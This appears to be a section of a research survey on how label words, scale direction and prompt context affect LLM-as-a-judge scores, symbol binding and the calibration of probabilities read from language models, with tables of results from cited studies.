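A closer test uses a rubric, the list of descriptions that defines each mark. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers in the rubric but kept the descriptions, so "excellent" was 5 in the original and 1 in the reversed version. They then converted the reversed marks back to the original scale, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each from 6. If a judge follows the descriptions, a text's converted mark should match its original mark.

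Judges also change their answers between identical runs, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the original rubric twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. The table gives the results for five of their seven judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries scored by people.

| Judge | Same marks when repeated | Same marks when reversed |
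|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |

Reversing the scale lowered agreement from the baseline by about 17 points for Gemma 4 and only about 4 for GPT-5.4, although the two models look equally robust if only the reversed-scale results are compared. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement with the reversed scale was below the baseline in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than 2 points in 30. On MT-Bench, which uses marks from 1 to 10, Gemma 4's agreement fell by 33 points.

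The reversal affected some criteria more than others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost the most agreement on coherence or relevance and the least on consistency, which a judge can check against the source article. This fits the equation, since a number preference should matter most where the text gives little reason to favour one mark. Kim and colleagues hypothesise a similar explanation, but some criteria don't fit it. Safety, for example, has fairly explicit rules but was among the most affected.

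Agreement can fall even if the judge has no preference for certain digits. A judge that usually treats high numbers as good may misinterpret the labels in a rubric where 1 is best. The test also misses a preference for the middle mark. A judge that favours 3 on a five-point scale favours it in both versions, and 3 converts to 3, so the preference raises agreement.

For judges that can mark each text twice, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the original and converted marks. This resembles averaging over swapped letters, but it uses the written marks. The average agreed better with human marks in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and dataset, though the rank correlation rose by at most 0.04. On benchmarks that compare two replies, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations and fell in two.

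Averaging the two marks turns a bias towards high marks into a bias towards the middle. For example, a judge that writes 4 for every text gets converted marks of 4 and 2, so its average is always 3. Part of the improvement may also come from averaging itself, because the average of any two runs has less random error and fewer ties than a single run.

The direction of the scale can change how the evaluated systems rank. On BiGGen-Bench, a collection of tasks with detailed rubrics, the two directions gave rankings with a Kendall correlation of only 0.286 when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The top-ranked system changed with the direction for two of the seven judges. The other five ranked the systems identically both ways, so a judge's sensitivity to direction can be a bigger problem than the scale itself.

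Changing the range of numbers has smaller effects on average. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, using scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They tested three levels of detail in the prompt, converted all ratings to a scale of 1 to 7, and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

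Over all combinations of model, scale and prompt, the average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. Changing the scale alone changed the rating by an average of 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity. The largest change was 0.93 points, for toxicity, and was due in large part to the scale from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the average effect on toxicity was 0.07 points.

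The likely reason is that zero suggests "none" or "neutral". On a toxicity scale from −3 to 3, a harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge may well give it 0, which converts to 4 rather than 1 on the scale of 1 to 7. Doing this for one harmless sentence in ten would raise the average rating of harmless sentences by 0.3 points. The judges overrated toxicity on this scale by 0.31 points on average, and prompts that described the marks in detail reduced the error. Because the problem is the meaning of the number, correcting for how often the judge writes "0" elsewhere would not necessarily fix it.

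The scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, which have more values, did slightly better than the two seven-point scales, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 points compared with 0.55. The scale also affected how the judges ranked. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best sentiment judges on the seven-point scales but came eighth to tenth on the scale from 0 to 100.

All these results from reversed and alternative scales use the marks that the judges wrote. They show that numbers affect judgments in practice. A weighted average of digit probabilities could be more sensitive, because it could reveal changes too small to alter the written mark, or less sensitive, because it could smooth out a jump from one mark to the next.

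### Probabilities with known right values

Comparing labels or scales shows that two readings differ, but not which is closer to the right one. Games of chance avoid this problem because the prompt determines the correct probabilities. For example, "heads" and "tails" should be equally probable after a sentence about a fair coin, and their probabilities should follow the weights after one about a weighted coin. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested language models with such situations in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*.

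Even in simple cases, the best models were poorly calibrated. Their probabilities depended on which words stood for the outcomes, how common those words were and what order they appeared in. GPT-4o mini often chose the first of two options regardless of the odds the prompt implied, while Llama 3.1 8B chose the second, so no fixed order of options would suit both models.

Known odds also fix the zero of the shared score, so a researcher can estimate a slope and an offset from a single label pair. Suppose a model gives "heads" a renormalised probability of 0.70 for a fair coin and 0.80 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The correct log-odds are 0 and 2.20, and the model's are 0.85 and 1.39. If there is no item-specific part, the offset is 0.85 and the slope is (1.39 − 0.85)/2.20, or about 0.25. Subtracting the offset corrects the fair coin's probability to 0.50. The weighted coin's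 probability becomes 0.63, still far below 0.90, because the model responds too weakly to the stated odds.

A model that chose the first option with the same probability, whatever odds the prompt stated, would have a slope of zero. Subtracting its offset would give 0.50 for every coin, and no other change to the offset could recover the stated odds.

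## Labels with assigned or reversed meanings

Labels can also cause a slope of zero when a prompt gives a word a new meaning and the model applies that meaning only some of the time. Researchers change labels in three main ways.

| Change | Example | Source of the label's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New symbol for the same answer | "A. Yes", "B. No" | The answer text beside the letter |
| Arbitrary symbol | "foo" for correct, "bar" for incorrect | An instruction or solved examples |
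| Reversed word | "No" for correct, "Yes" for incorrect | An instruction or solved examples, against the usual meaning |

In all three cases, the model has to work out the answer and find the label that the prompt assigns to it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls the ability to connect an answer option with its symbol "symbol binding". Letters in a list are the easiest case, because the format is common and the answer's text appears next to the letter. "Foo" has no usual meaning to help or hinder the model, whereas the usual meaning of "No" favours the wrong label when "No" has to mean "correct".

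The normal meanings of the answer words can make a measurement inaccurate even if the model prefers neither word. Suppose a model can perfectly tell 50 correct statements from 50 incorrect ones, and the prompt tells it to write "No" for the correct ones and "Yes" for the others. It follows this rule for 60% of each group and uses the words' normal meanings for the rest. It then writes "No" for 30 correct and 20 incorrect statements, so each word appears 50 times. Its accuracy is only 60%, and subtracting an offset can't correct the errors because the model doesn't favor either word overall.

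### What models do with new, arbitrary and reversed labels

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, trained models on small sets of examples to judge whether one sentence implies another. They compared four kinds of labels: yes/no, pairs with a similar meaning such as true/false, arbitrary pairs such as cat/dog, and reversed pairs such as no/yes. The models learned fastest with yes/no and by far slowest with arbitrary and reversed pairs. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT (235 million parameters) was 22.2 points lower with no/yes than with yes/no.

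The labels mattered more than the question. T0, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, learned the task faster with an irrelevant question (whether the paragraph started with "the") and yes/no labels than with the right question and cat/dog labels. The prompts never explained that "cat" meant yes, so the models had to work this out from the examples. The results therefore show how quickly models learn a mapping, not whether they can follow one stated in the prompt.

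Binding can fail even with ordinary letters. When Robinson and colleagues offered GPT-3 the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, it favoured A, which was pizza. When they reversed the list, it still favoured A, which was now French beans. To measure how much order affects a model's choice, they presented each question with its options in every possible order and recorded how often the model chose the option it picked most. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 25%, and one that picks the same option in every order scores 100%.

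On this measure, GPT-3 did about half as well as Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code and on instructions, respectively. Those two models also did better when they answered by letter. With five solved examples, Codex scored 83.0% on OpenBookQA by letter and 65.6% with the best method of scoring the options' text, while GPT-3 scored 41.4% and 57.4%. Consistency across orders is an imperfect test of binding, because a model that connects letters and options perfectly can still change its answer with the order if it barely favours one option and has a small preference for A.

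In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested arbitrary and reversed labels without changing the models' weights. Their prompts contained 16 solved examples per class. In the fully reversed version, every example had the opposite label, so a positive film review was labeled "negative". The researchers still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should score far below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Scored against the reversed labels, its accuracy was 77.5%, still 12.8 points lower than with normal labels.

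When the labels were reversed, smaller models hardly changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3's accuracy against the true labels fell only to about the level of guessing. With foo/bar, the large models lost little accuracy and the small ones lost a lot. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, did better than PaLM with foo/bar, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters, but was worse at following reversed labels. With those, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never dropped below guessing. These opposite effects of instruction tuning suggest that reversed labels test more than the ability to learn a mapping.

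In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to make models rely more on the mapping in the prompt. They further trained Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets, replacing the labels with random words, numbers and strings of letters. The table shows average accuracy on 11 other datasets when the prompt included an instruction and solved examples. Guessing would score 42.4%.

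| Flan-PaLM size | Usual labels, before | Usual labels, after | Unrelated labels, before | Unrelated labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

Symbol tuning also raised accuracy on reversed labels by 26.5 to 34.0 points, although the training data contained no reversed labels. The models had started far below 50%, so the gain brought them on average only to about the level of guessing. The training seems to have made the models rely less on the words' usual meanings without making them reliable at using the opposite ones.

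A prompt can also state outright which word stands for which class. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested such prompts on nine two-class datasets, without solved examples. GPT-4 did almost as well with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar" as with natural labels, but reversed labels lowered its accuracy by 15.7 points on average. ChatGPT, the weaker model, lost 11.8 points. When the researchers reversed the datasets' own class names, such as "entailment" and "contradiction", GPT-4 did no better than guessing on average, though large models could still do well on some tasks, such as judging sentiment. Asking for reasoning before the answer helped the larger models but left a large gap.

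*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight newer small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none of them learned reversed labels from examples either. However, the instruction still asked for a normal classification, such as POS or NEG for the sentiment of a review, so a model that ignored the contradictory examples was arguably following the instruction.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) measured how well four open models' verdicts matched benchmark answers when "No", "False" or "0" meant "correct". The table gives the AUROC, averaged over several tasks and five wordings.

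| Model | "No" means correct | "False" means correct | "0" means correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.479 | 0.469 | 0.754 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.579 | 0.453 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.802 | 0.753 | 0.838 |

Llama's verdicts were no better than guessing when the reversed label was "No" or "False", but much better when it was "0", probably because "0" has a weaker usual meaning. An offset is unlikely to explain the low scores, because it leaves AUROC unchanged.

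### Deciding before labelling

Experiments on models' internal activations give more direct evidence that models compute the answer before they select the label. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a hidden state at every token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In activation patching, researchers save an activation from one prompt, insert it while the model processes another, and see how the output changes.

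In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, answers MMLU questions. They identified 45 components that directly raise the logit of the correct letter and replaced their activations with those from a question with a different answer. This was enough to move most of Chinchilla's answers to the other question's letter.

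Two kinds of attention heads contributed much to the model's choice of the correct letter. "Content gatherers" carried information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads used this information to find the matching letter and raise its logit. Each letter comes before its option in the prompt, and a hidden state contains nothing from later text, so the state at "B" can't encode whether option B is right. The model has to evaluate the option first and then attend back to its letter.

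This mechanism only partly worked with other labels. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters, a simplified version of the correct letter heads' attention still recovered a third to a half of the loss. When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently rely partly on an option's place in the list and partly on the familiar letters.

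Smaller versions of Chinchilla failed to bind letters to the options they label. In one test, the models had to pick which of four options was the string "concent", a task that requires no knowledge. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so their label mass was close to one even though they could not pick the right letter. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% by letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% by option text.

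Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used pairs of prompts that asked the same question but listed the right option in different places. They kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly both times, then replaced the hidden state at the last token of one prompt with the state from the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched to the other prompt's letter when they replaced the state at layer 24. When the other prompt labelled its options Q, Z, R and X, the replacement decisively favoured the new letter only from layer 29.

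To see what happened between these layers, the researchers converted each layer's hidden state into token probabilities, as if it were the last layer. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the prompt's letters at layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when the right option was in the same place in both prompts but one prompt used letters and the other used numbers. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 its symbol. The late switch could explain why some models do badly with unusual labels.

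These experiments changed only the end of the prompt, so they could miss a decision that the model made earlier. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to predict which option the model would choose. The classifiers could already do this right after the last option. The researchers then shuffled the letters, leaving the options in place, and applied the same classifiers. Right after the options, the classifiers still identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter, while just before the answer they identified the new letter but not the position.

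Reading the winner from a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses that information there. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the hidden state that the classifiers used. The patch had almost no effect right after the last option but a strong effect at the token before the answer.

Another experiment by Wong and colleagues complicates the idea that the letter comes in late. They patched the hidden states at the end of each option, using two prompts that differed only in which letter belonged to the right option. In Llama, copying only the signal that marks an option as right restored 87% of the original letter's advantage when they copied between options with the same letter, and none of it when they copied between options with the same text. They conclude that this signal is coupled to the letter. A simpler explanation is that options with the same text are either right in both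 prompts or wrong in both, so copying the signal between them changes almost nothing.

Copying the whole hidden state between options with the same text restored the original letter, fully in Llama and by 76% in Qwen, so these states probably already contain the option's letter. Together, the results suggest that models connect letters with options as they read the list, but pick out the chosen option's letter only just before answering.

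Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used arbitrary labels to test whether a model represents an answer separately from its label. The solved examples in one prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and those in the other used "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The prompts ended in different questions, and the model answered "true" to the first and "dog" to the second. The researchers then copied the hidden state at the last token from the first prompt into the second. If this state holds the answer separately from its label, the model should output "cat", which it gave for neither prompt on its own.

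In Gemma 7B, patching layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label pairs. Patching earlier layers mostly left the output as "dog", and patching later layers increasingly changed it to "true". The middle layers therefore hold an answer that the model can still express in either pair of words. Tao and colleagues mostly used cases in which the model was already at least 70% accurate, so their results provide little evidence about how mappings fail.

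There is less evidence on how models process reversed labels internally. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) reports that when the solved examples given to a model had systematically wrong labels, stopping at an earlier layer gave more accurate answers than running the whole model. This fits an account in which the model first computes the usual answer and later layers shift it towards the labels in the examples.

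### One probability, two explanations

A low probability for the right label can mean that the model reached the wrong answer, or that it reached the right answer but failed to map it to the label. To see why the label probabilities can't separate these cases, let $p$ be the probability that a model settles on the right answer to a question with two labels. Let $m$ be the probability that it maps its answer to the assigned label, and suppose that a failed mapping always produces the other label. If the two steps are independent, the probability of the right label is

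$$P = pm + (1 - p)(1 - m)$$

The second term covers cases where a wrong answer still produces the right label because the mapping also failed. Swapping $p$ and $m$ doesn't change the result, so a model with $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.6$ gives the right label a probability of 0.58, as does one with $p = 0.6$ and $m = 0.9$. If $m$ is 0.5, the result is 0.5 for any $p$.

Separating the two requires other evidence, such as hidden states from before the mapping or a control task that needs no knowledge. Wiegreffe and colleagues used prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All their models could write the colour without error, so mistakes with lettered options must have come from the format. During Olmo 7B's training, accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000, while accuracy on harder benchmarks was still poor.

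Evaluators could run the same control with their own labels, including reversed ones. If a model fails, the mapping is unreliable, but passing does not prove that the mapping works on harder questions. The fully trained Olmo model passed the colour test with letters, but on harder datasets the right letter had only a small lead over the others, even when the model answered correctly.

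## How the choice of label changes calibration

Accuracy depends only on which label is most probable, but the size of its lead matters when someone reads the probability as confidence. A model can give the same answers with two label pairs yet look cautious with one and certain with the other. In the equation $\delta_v(x) = a_v\, s(x) + b_v + e_v(x)$, the slope $a_v$, the offset $b_v$ and the item-specific part $e_v(x)$ each distort confidence differently, and correcting one can leave the others unchanged.

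### What each term does to a calibrated score

Suppose one label pair gives perfectly calibrated probabilities, and a second pair shifts or scales the log-odds. An offset of 1 moves log-odds of 0 to 1, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.73. A slope of 2 moves log-odds of 1 to 2, which turns 0.73 into 0.88.

The table shows the effect of these changes on 600 statements in three groups of 200, with original log-odds of −1, 0 and 1. The groups contain 54, 100 and 146 true statements, so the original probabilities match the frequencies. ECE here compares the probability of "true" with the share of statements that are true.

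| Change to the log-odds | Probabilities of "true" | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Offset of 1 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Slope of 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| +1 for half of each group, −1 for the other half | 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The offset and the slope damage calibration but not ranking. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule. If $f$ is the score and $g$ is any strictly increasing function, then

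$$\text{AUROC}(g \circ f) = \text{AUROC}(f)$$

because $g(f(x^+)) > g(f(x^-))$ exactly when $f(x^+) > f(x^-)$. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ undoes the slope in the table, and subtracting 1 from the log-odds undoes the offset.

No single rescaling can undo the change in the last row. The 200 statements that now have a probability of 0.50 consist of 100 from the lowest group, of which 27 are true, and 100 from the highest group, of which 73 are true. A rescaling gives equal scores the same new value, so it can't separate the two groups. The best rescaling would reduce ECE to zero, but AUROC would stay at 0.63 and the Brier score would be 0.232, compared with 0.215 for the original probabilities.

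The last row could come from item-specific effects or from a dataset that mixes two label pairs, one with an offset of +1 and the other with an offset of −1. Each pair on its own would still have an AUROC of 0.70, which would fall only when a researcher pools the pairs. Anyone who recorded which pair went with which statement can subtract each pair's offset and recover the original ranking, but there is no such record for correcting item-specific effects.

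Plaud and colleagues deliberately mixed label pairs by assigning A and B at random, and their results show that a model can respond little to swapping the letters and still be poorly calibrated. The swap affected Qwen 2.5 7B far less than Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen had the highest ECE of the four models, 0.346 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ and 0.194 on true/false statements made from MMLU. Llama had the lowest, 0.114 and 0.060. A steep slope would explain both of Qwen's results, since it produces extreme probabilities, which an offset barely changes but which make the model very overconfident when it is wrong.

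All of this applies to the probability of one fixed answer, such as "true". Many studies instead score the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, and an offset can change how statements rank by that confidence. Suppose two statements have log-odds of 1.5 and −2. The model answers "true" to the first with confidence 0.82 and "false" to the second with confidence 0.88. Adding an offset of 1 to both log-odds changes the confidences to 0.92 and 0.73, so the order reverses although both answers stay the same.

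With more than two options, even changing the temperature can reorder questions by confidence. Suppose one question has two options at 0.73 and 0.27, and another has four at 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top probabilities to 0.88 and 0.94, so the second question now has the higher confidence. The top option within each question never changes.

### Calibration before and after chat training

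The idea that label probabilities can serve as reliable confidence estimates owes much to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any training to follow instructions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, and was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out the full answer.

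"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also introduced a format that many later studies have copied. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The model's probability for (A) is used as the probability that the proposed answer is correct, called P(True). When tested on a mix of correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

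Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without solved examples, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, as one would expect if they mostly changed the slope and offset of the reading.

Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help. A preference against the phrase would act as a negative offset, which temperature scaling can't correct. But the phrase also makes the task harder, since the model has to decide whether each of the other options is right instead of only comparing them.

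Kadavath and colleagues then looked briefly at a model trained further with human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer. The model seemed badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, that temperature reduces log-odds of 5 to 2, which lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.88. The same temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that the training had mostly made the slope steeper. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature can't repair.

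In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets with two prompts. They recorded the probability of the letter each model wrote, without renormalising. Most models were clearly overconfident, but among the ten most accurate, the probability still separated right from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Average AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo.

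More accurate models had higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relationship with accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that better models will rank their answers better without becoming better calibrated. The evidence for the claim about calibration is weaker, because with only 14 models, a measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a fairly strong negative true correlation.

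A probability that ranks answers well can be useful even if it is poorly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when the probability fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 labelled questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus two for a wrong answer.

Newer tests still show that good ranking and good calibration don't always occur together. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 for separating right from wrong answers but an ECE of 0.331. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. Rescaling on a random half of the data gave nearly every confidence method a low ECE, even methods whose original confidence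 was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. When labelled data are available for rescaling, a low ECE is therefore little help in choosing between methods, and AUROC is more useful.

The question format also affects whether a calibration test can detect an offset. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to return decisions with probabilities, on items for which exactly one of three labels is right. When separate questions ask whether each label applies, the probability of "yes" should average one third, whatever the right answers are, but Jev's average was 0.380. When Jev chooses among the three labels instead, its probabilities sum to one, so they always average one third and the excess can't appear. The excess wasn't simply a preference for the word "yes", because on negated questions Jev leaned slightly towards "yes" in one dataset and away from it in the other.

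### Renormalising can change the ranking

Renormalising may look like one more rescaling, but it divides each question by a different number. If $M(x)$ is the label mass and $q(x)$ the renormalised probability of "True", then

$$\log P(\text{True} \mid x) = \log M(x) + \log q(x)$$

The label mass varies from question to question, so it acts like an item-specific effect on the raw probability. If the model is likely to begin its answer with some other word, the question gets a low score even when "True" is much more probable than "False".

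*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating language models' confidence. Its default P(True) prompt lists "(A) True" and "(B) False". The models usually answer with a letter, but the library reads the raw probability of the word "True" at that position. In three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together typically had less than one ten-millionth of the probability. The table gives the average AUROC for judging whether the models' own answers were correct, on 500 questions from each dataset.

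| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", renormalised | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" against "(B", same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" against "B", after "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The first three rows use the same prompts and the same next-token distributions, so only the scoring rule differs. Most studies of labels lack such a comparison. On TriviaQA, which has no answer options, the word pair and the letter pair perform about equally well. On MMLU, the word pair's AUROC is almost 0.10 higher, probably because the prompt quotes a multiple-choice question with its own options A to D. A model that writes "A" may be answering the quoted question instead of judging the proposed answer, and how much this raises the probability of "A" depends on the question. A fixed offset could not produce this difference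 in AUROC.

Low label mass is a reason to check a score against known answers, but it doesn't settle whether the score is useful. Scores from "True" and "False" ranked answers well even though those words had almost no probability. In a second task, Guo and colleagues asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Label mass was again tiny, but the renormalised forecast was no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.493 for the three Qwen3 models. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average AUROC to 0.615.

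The better forecast was still poorly calibrated. Its average Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always predicting 0.5.

The same check would help interpret other poor results for P(True). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) in three models. Gemini's AUROC was 0.507, compared with 0.812 for its stated confidence. The model may be unable to judge its own answers in this format, but a badly chosen answer string could give the same result.

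### The same answer after different text

Guo and colleagues changed what they read from a fixed prompt, whereas Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the scored answer fixed and changed the text before it. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 combinations. Each model first gave a short answer and stated the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the judgment of whether the answer was correct the same throughout.

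They varied the context for the token score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In the first context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer. In the second, "Answer:" moves to the start of the reply. In the third, the user's message is the original request for a short guess and a probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:". The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

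| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Request for a guess and a probability, "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The mean score rose almost fivefold from the first context to the third and AUROC rose by 0.189, but average ECE hardly changed. ECE does not reflect the shift in scores because it ignores whether they are too high or too low. In the first context, the mean token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models mostly looked underconfident. In the third, it was above accuracy in all 20, so they looked overconfident about the same answers.

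Kim and Kang calculated AUROC separately for each model and dataset, and it rose in all 20 combinations. The new text must have raised the scores of some answers relative to others, so part of its effect was item-specific, in the terms of the equation. A change of scale alone would have kept the answers in the same order and left AUROC unchanged. Pooling different offsets can't explain the rise either, because each AUROC covers only one model and one dataset.

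Kim and Kang's experiment varied the context, though, and didn't directly test label words. They changed the instruction, the word that introduces the answer and the place where the reply begins, but scored the same answer string each time, apart from a difference in the space before it.

The instruction mattered most. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, replacing the plain question with a request for only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. When the reply began with "Guess:", also asking for a probability barely affected the ranking (AUROC went from 0.759 to 0.757). Requesting a short guess may help because a chat model often answers a plain question with a full sentence, which takes probability away from the short answer by an amount that varies with the question. The request would prevent much of that loss. Kim and Kang don't attribute the change to any one part of the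 prompt.

Part of the rise in the mean score is a selection effect. The models had produced these answers in the third context by choosing the most probable token at each step, so they were bound to score well there. To see whether the selection effect also explained the better ranking, Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers the models had given to the short-guess instruction. AUROC was 0.573 with the plain question and 0.730 after "Guess:", so most of the gain remained.

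The change also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was less consistent in the non-instruction-tuned versions of the five models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations.

When the models saw lettered options and answered with a letter, the AUROC comparison between token scores and stated confidence also shifted less, by 0.043 on average compared with 0.189 in the main experiment. This test is the closest to an ordinary label readout. Both of its prompts already limited the answer to a letter, plus a probability in one case, which probably explains much of the difference. The main result is therefore a poor guide to how much changing Yes/No to True/False would alter a ranking.

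The prompt can easily determine which method performs better. The stated probabilities never changed and had an average AUROC of 0.702, but they beat the token score in the first context and lost to it in the third. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better method changed and the statistical intervals supported both results.

### What to report with a calibration figure

Two calibration figures are comparable only if they use probabilities read from the model in the same way. A report therefore has to list the labels, the meaning assigned to each, and whether the researchers swapped or randomised them. It also has to list the exact strings it counts, including any leading space. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the choice of tokens to represent the answer affects the measured confidence even on multiple-choice questions.

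*UniJev* (2026), a paper on decision models, describes how it reads probabilities from general-purpose models in enough detail to repeat. It labels up to 26 options A to Z and larger sets AA, AB and so on. It compares logits if every label is a single token, and uses the probability of the whole string if the tokeniser splits a label. It then renormalises over the labels and takes the highest probability as the confidence. A report should also give the label mass, which is the total probability on the labels before renormalising.

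Researchers need to report the full prompt, including the chat formatting and any words they put at the start of the reply, because these details can change the model's confidence. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's.

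Studies compute ECE in different ways, so a reported ECE needs a description of the method. Kadavath and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups with equal numbers of predictions and counted only the most probable option for each question. They note that counting every option would have given a lower ECE. Kim and Kang instead used ten groups covering equal ranges of probability. The rheumatology study had to specify which group a probability on a boundary belongs to, because several of its models often gave such probabilities.

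A report has to describe any correction and the data used to fit it. Kim and Kang fitted a flexible increasing function that turned token scores into calibrated probabilities in one context, then applied it to the same answers in another. The Brier score was worse than with a function fitted in the right context, by an average of 0.124 when they moved the function from the "Guess:" context to the plain question and 0.149 in the other direction. The transferred function did worse in all 20 combinations in both directions, so a temperature or confidence threshold chosen with one prompt needs to be refitted before use with another.

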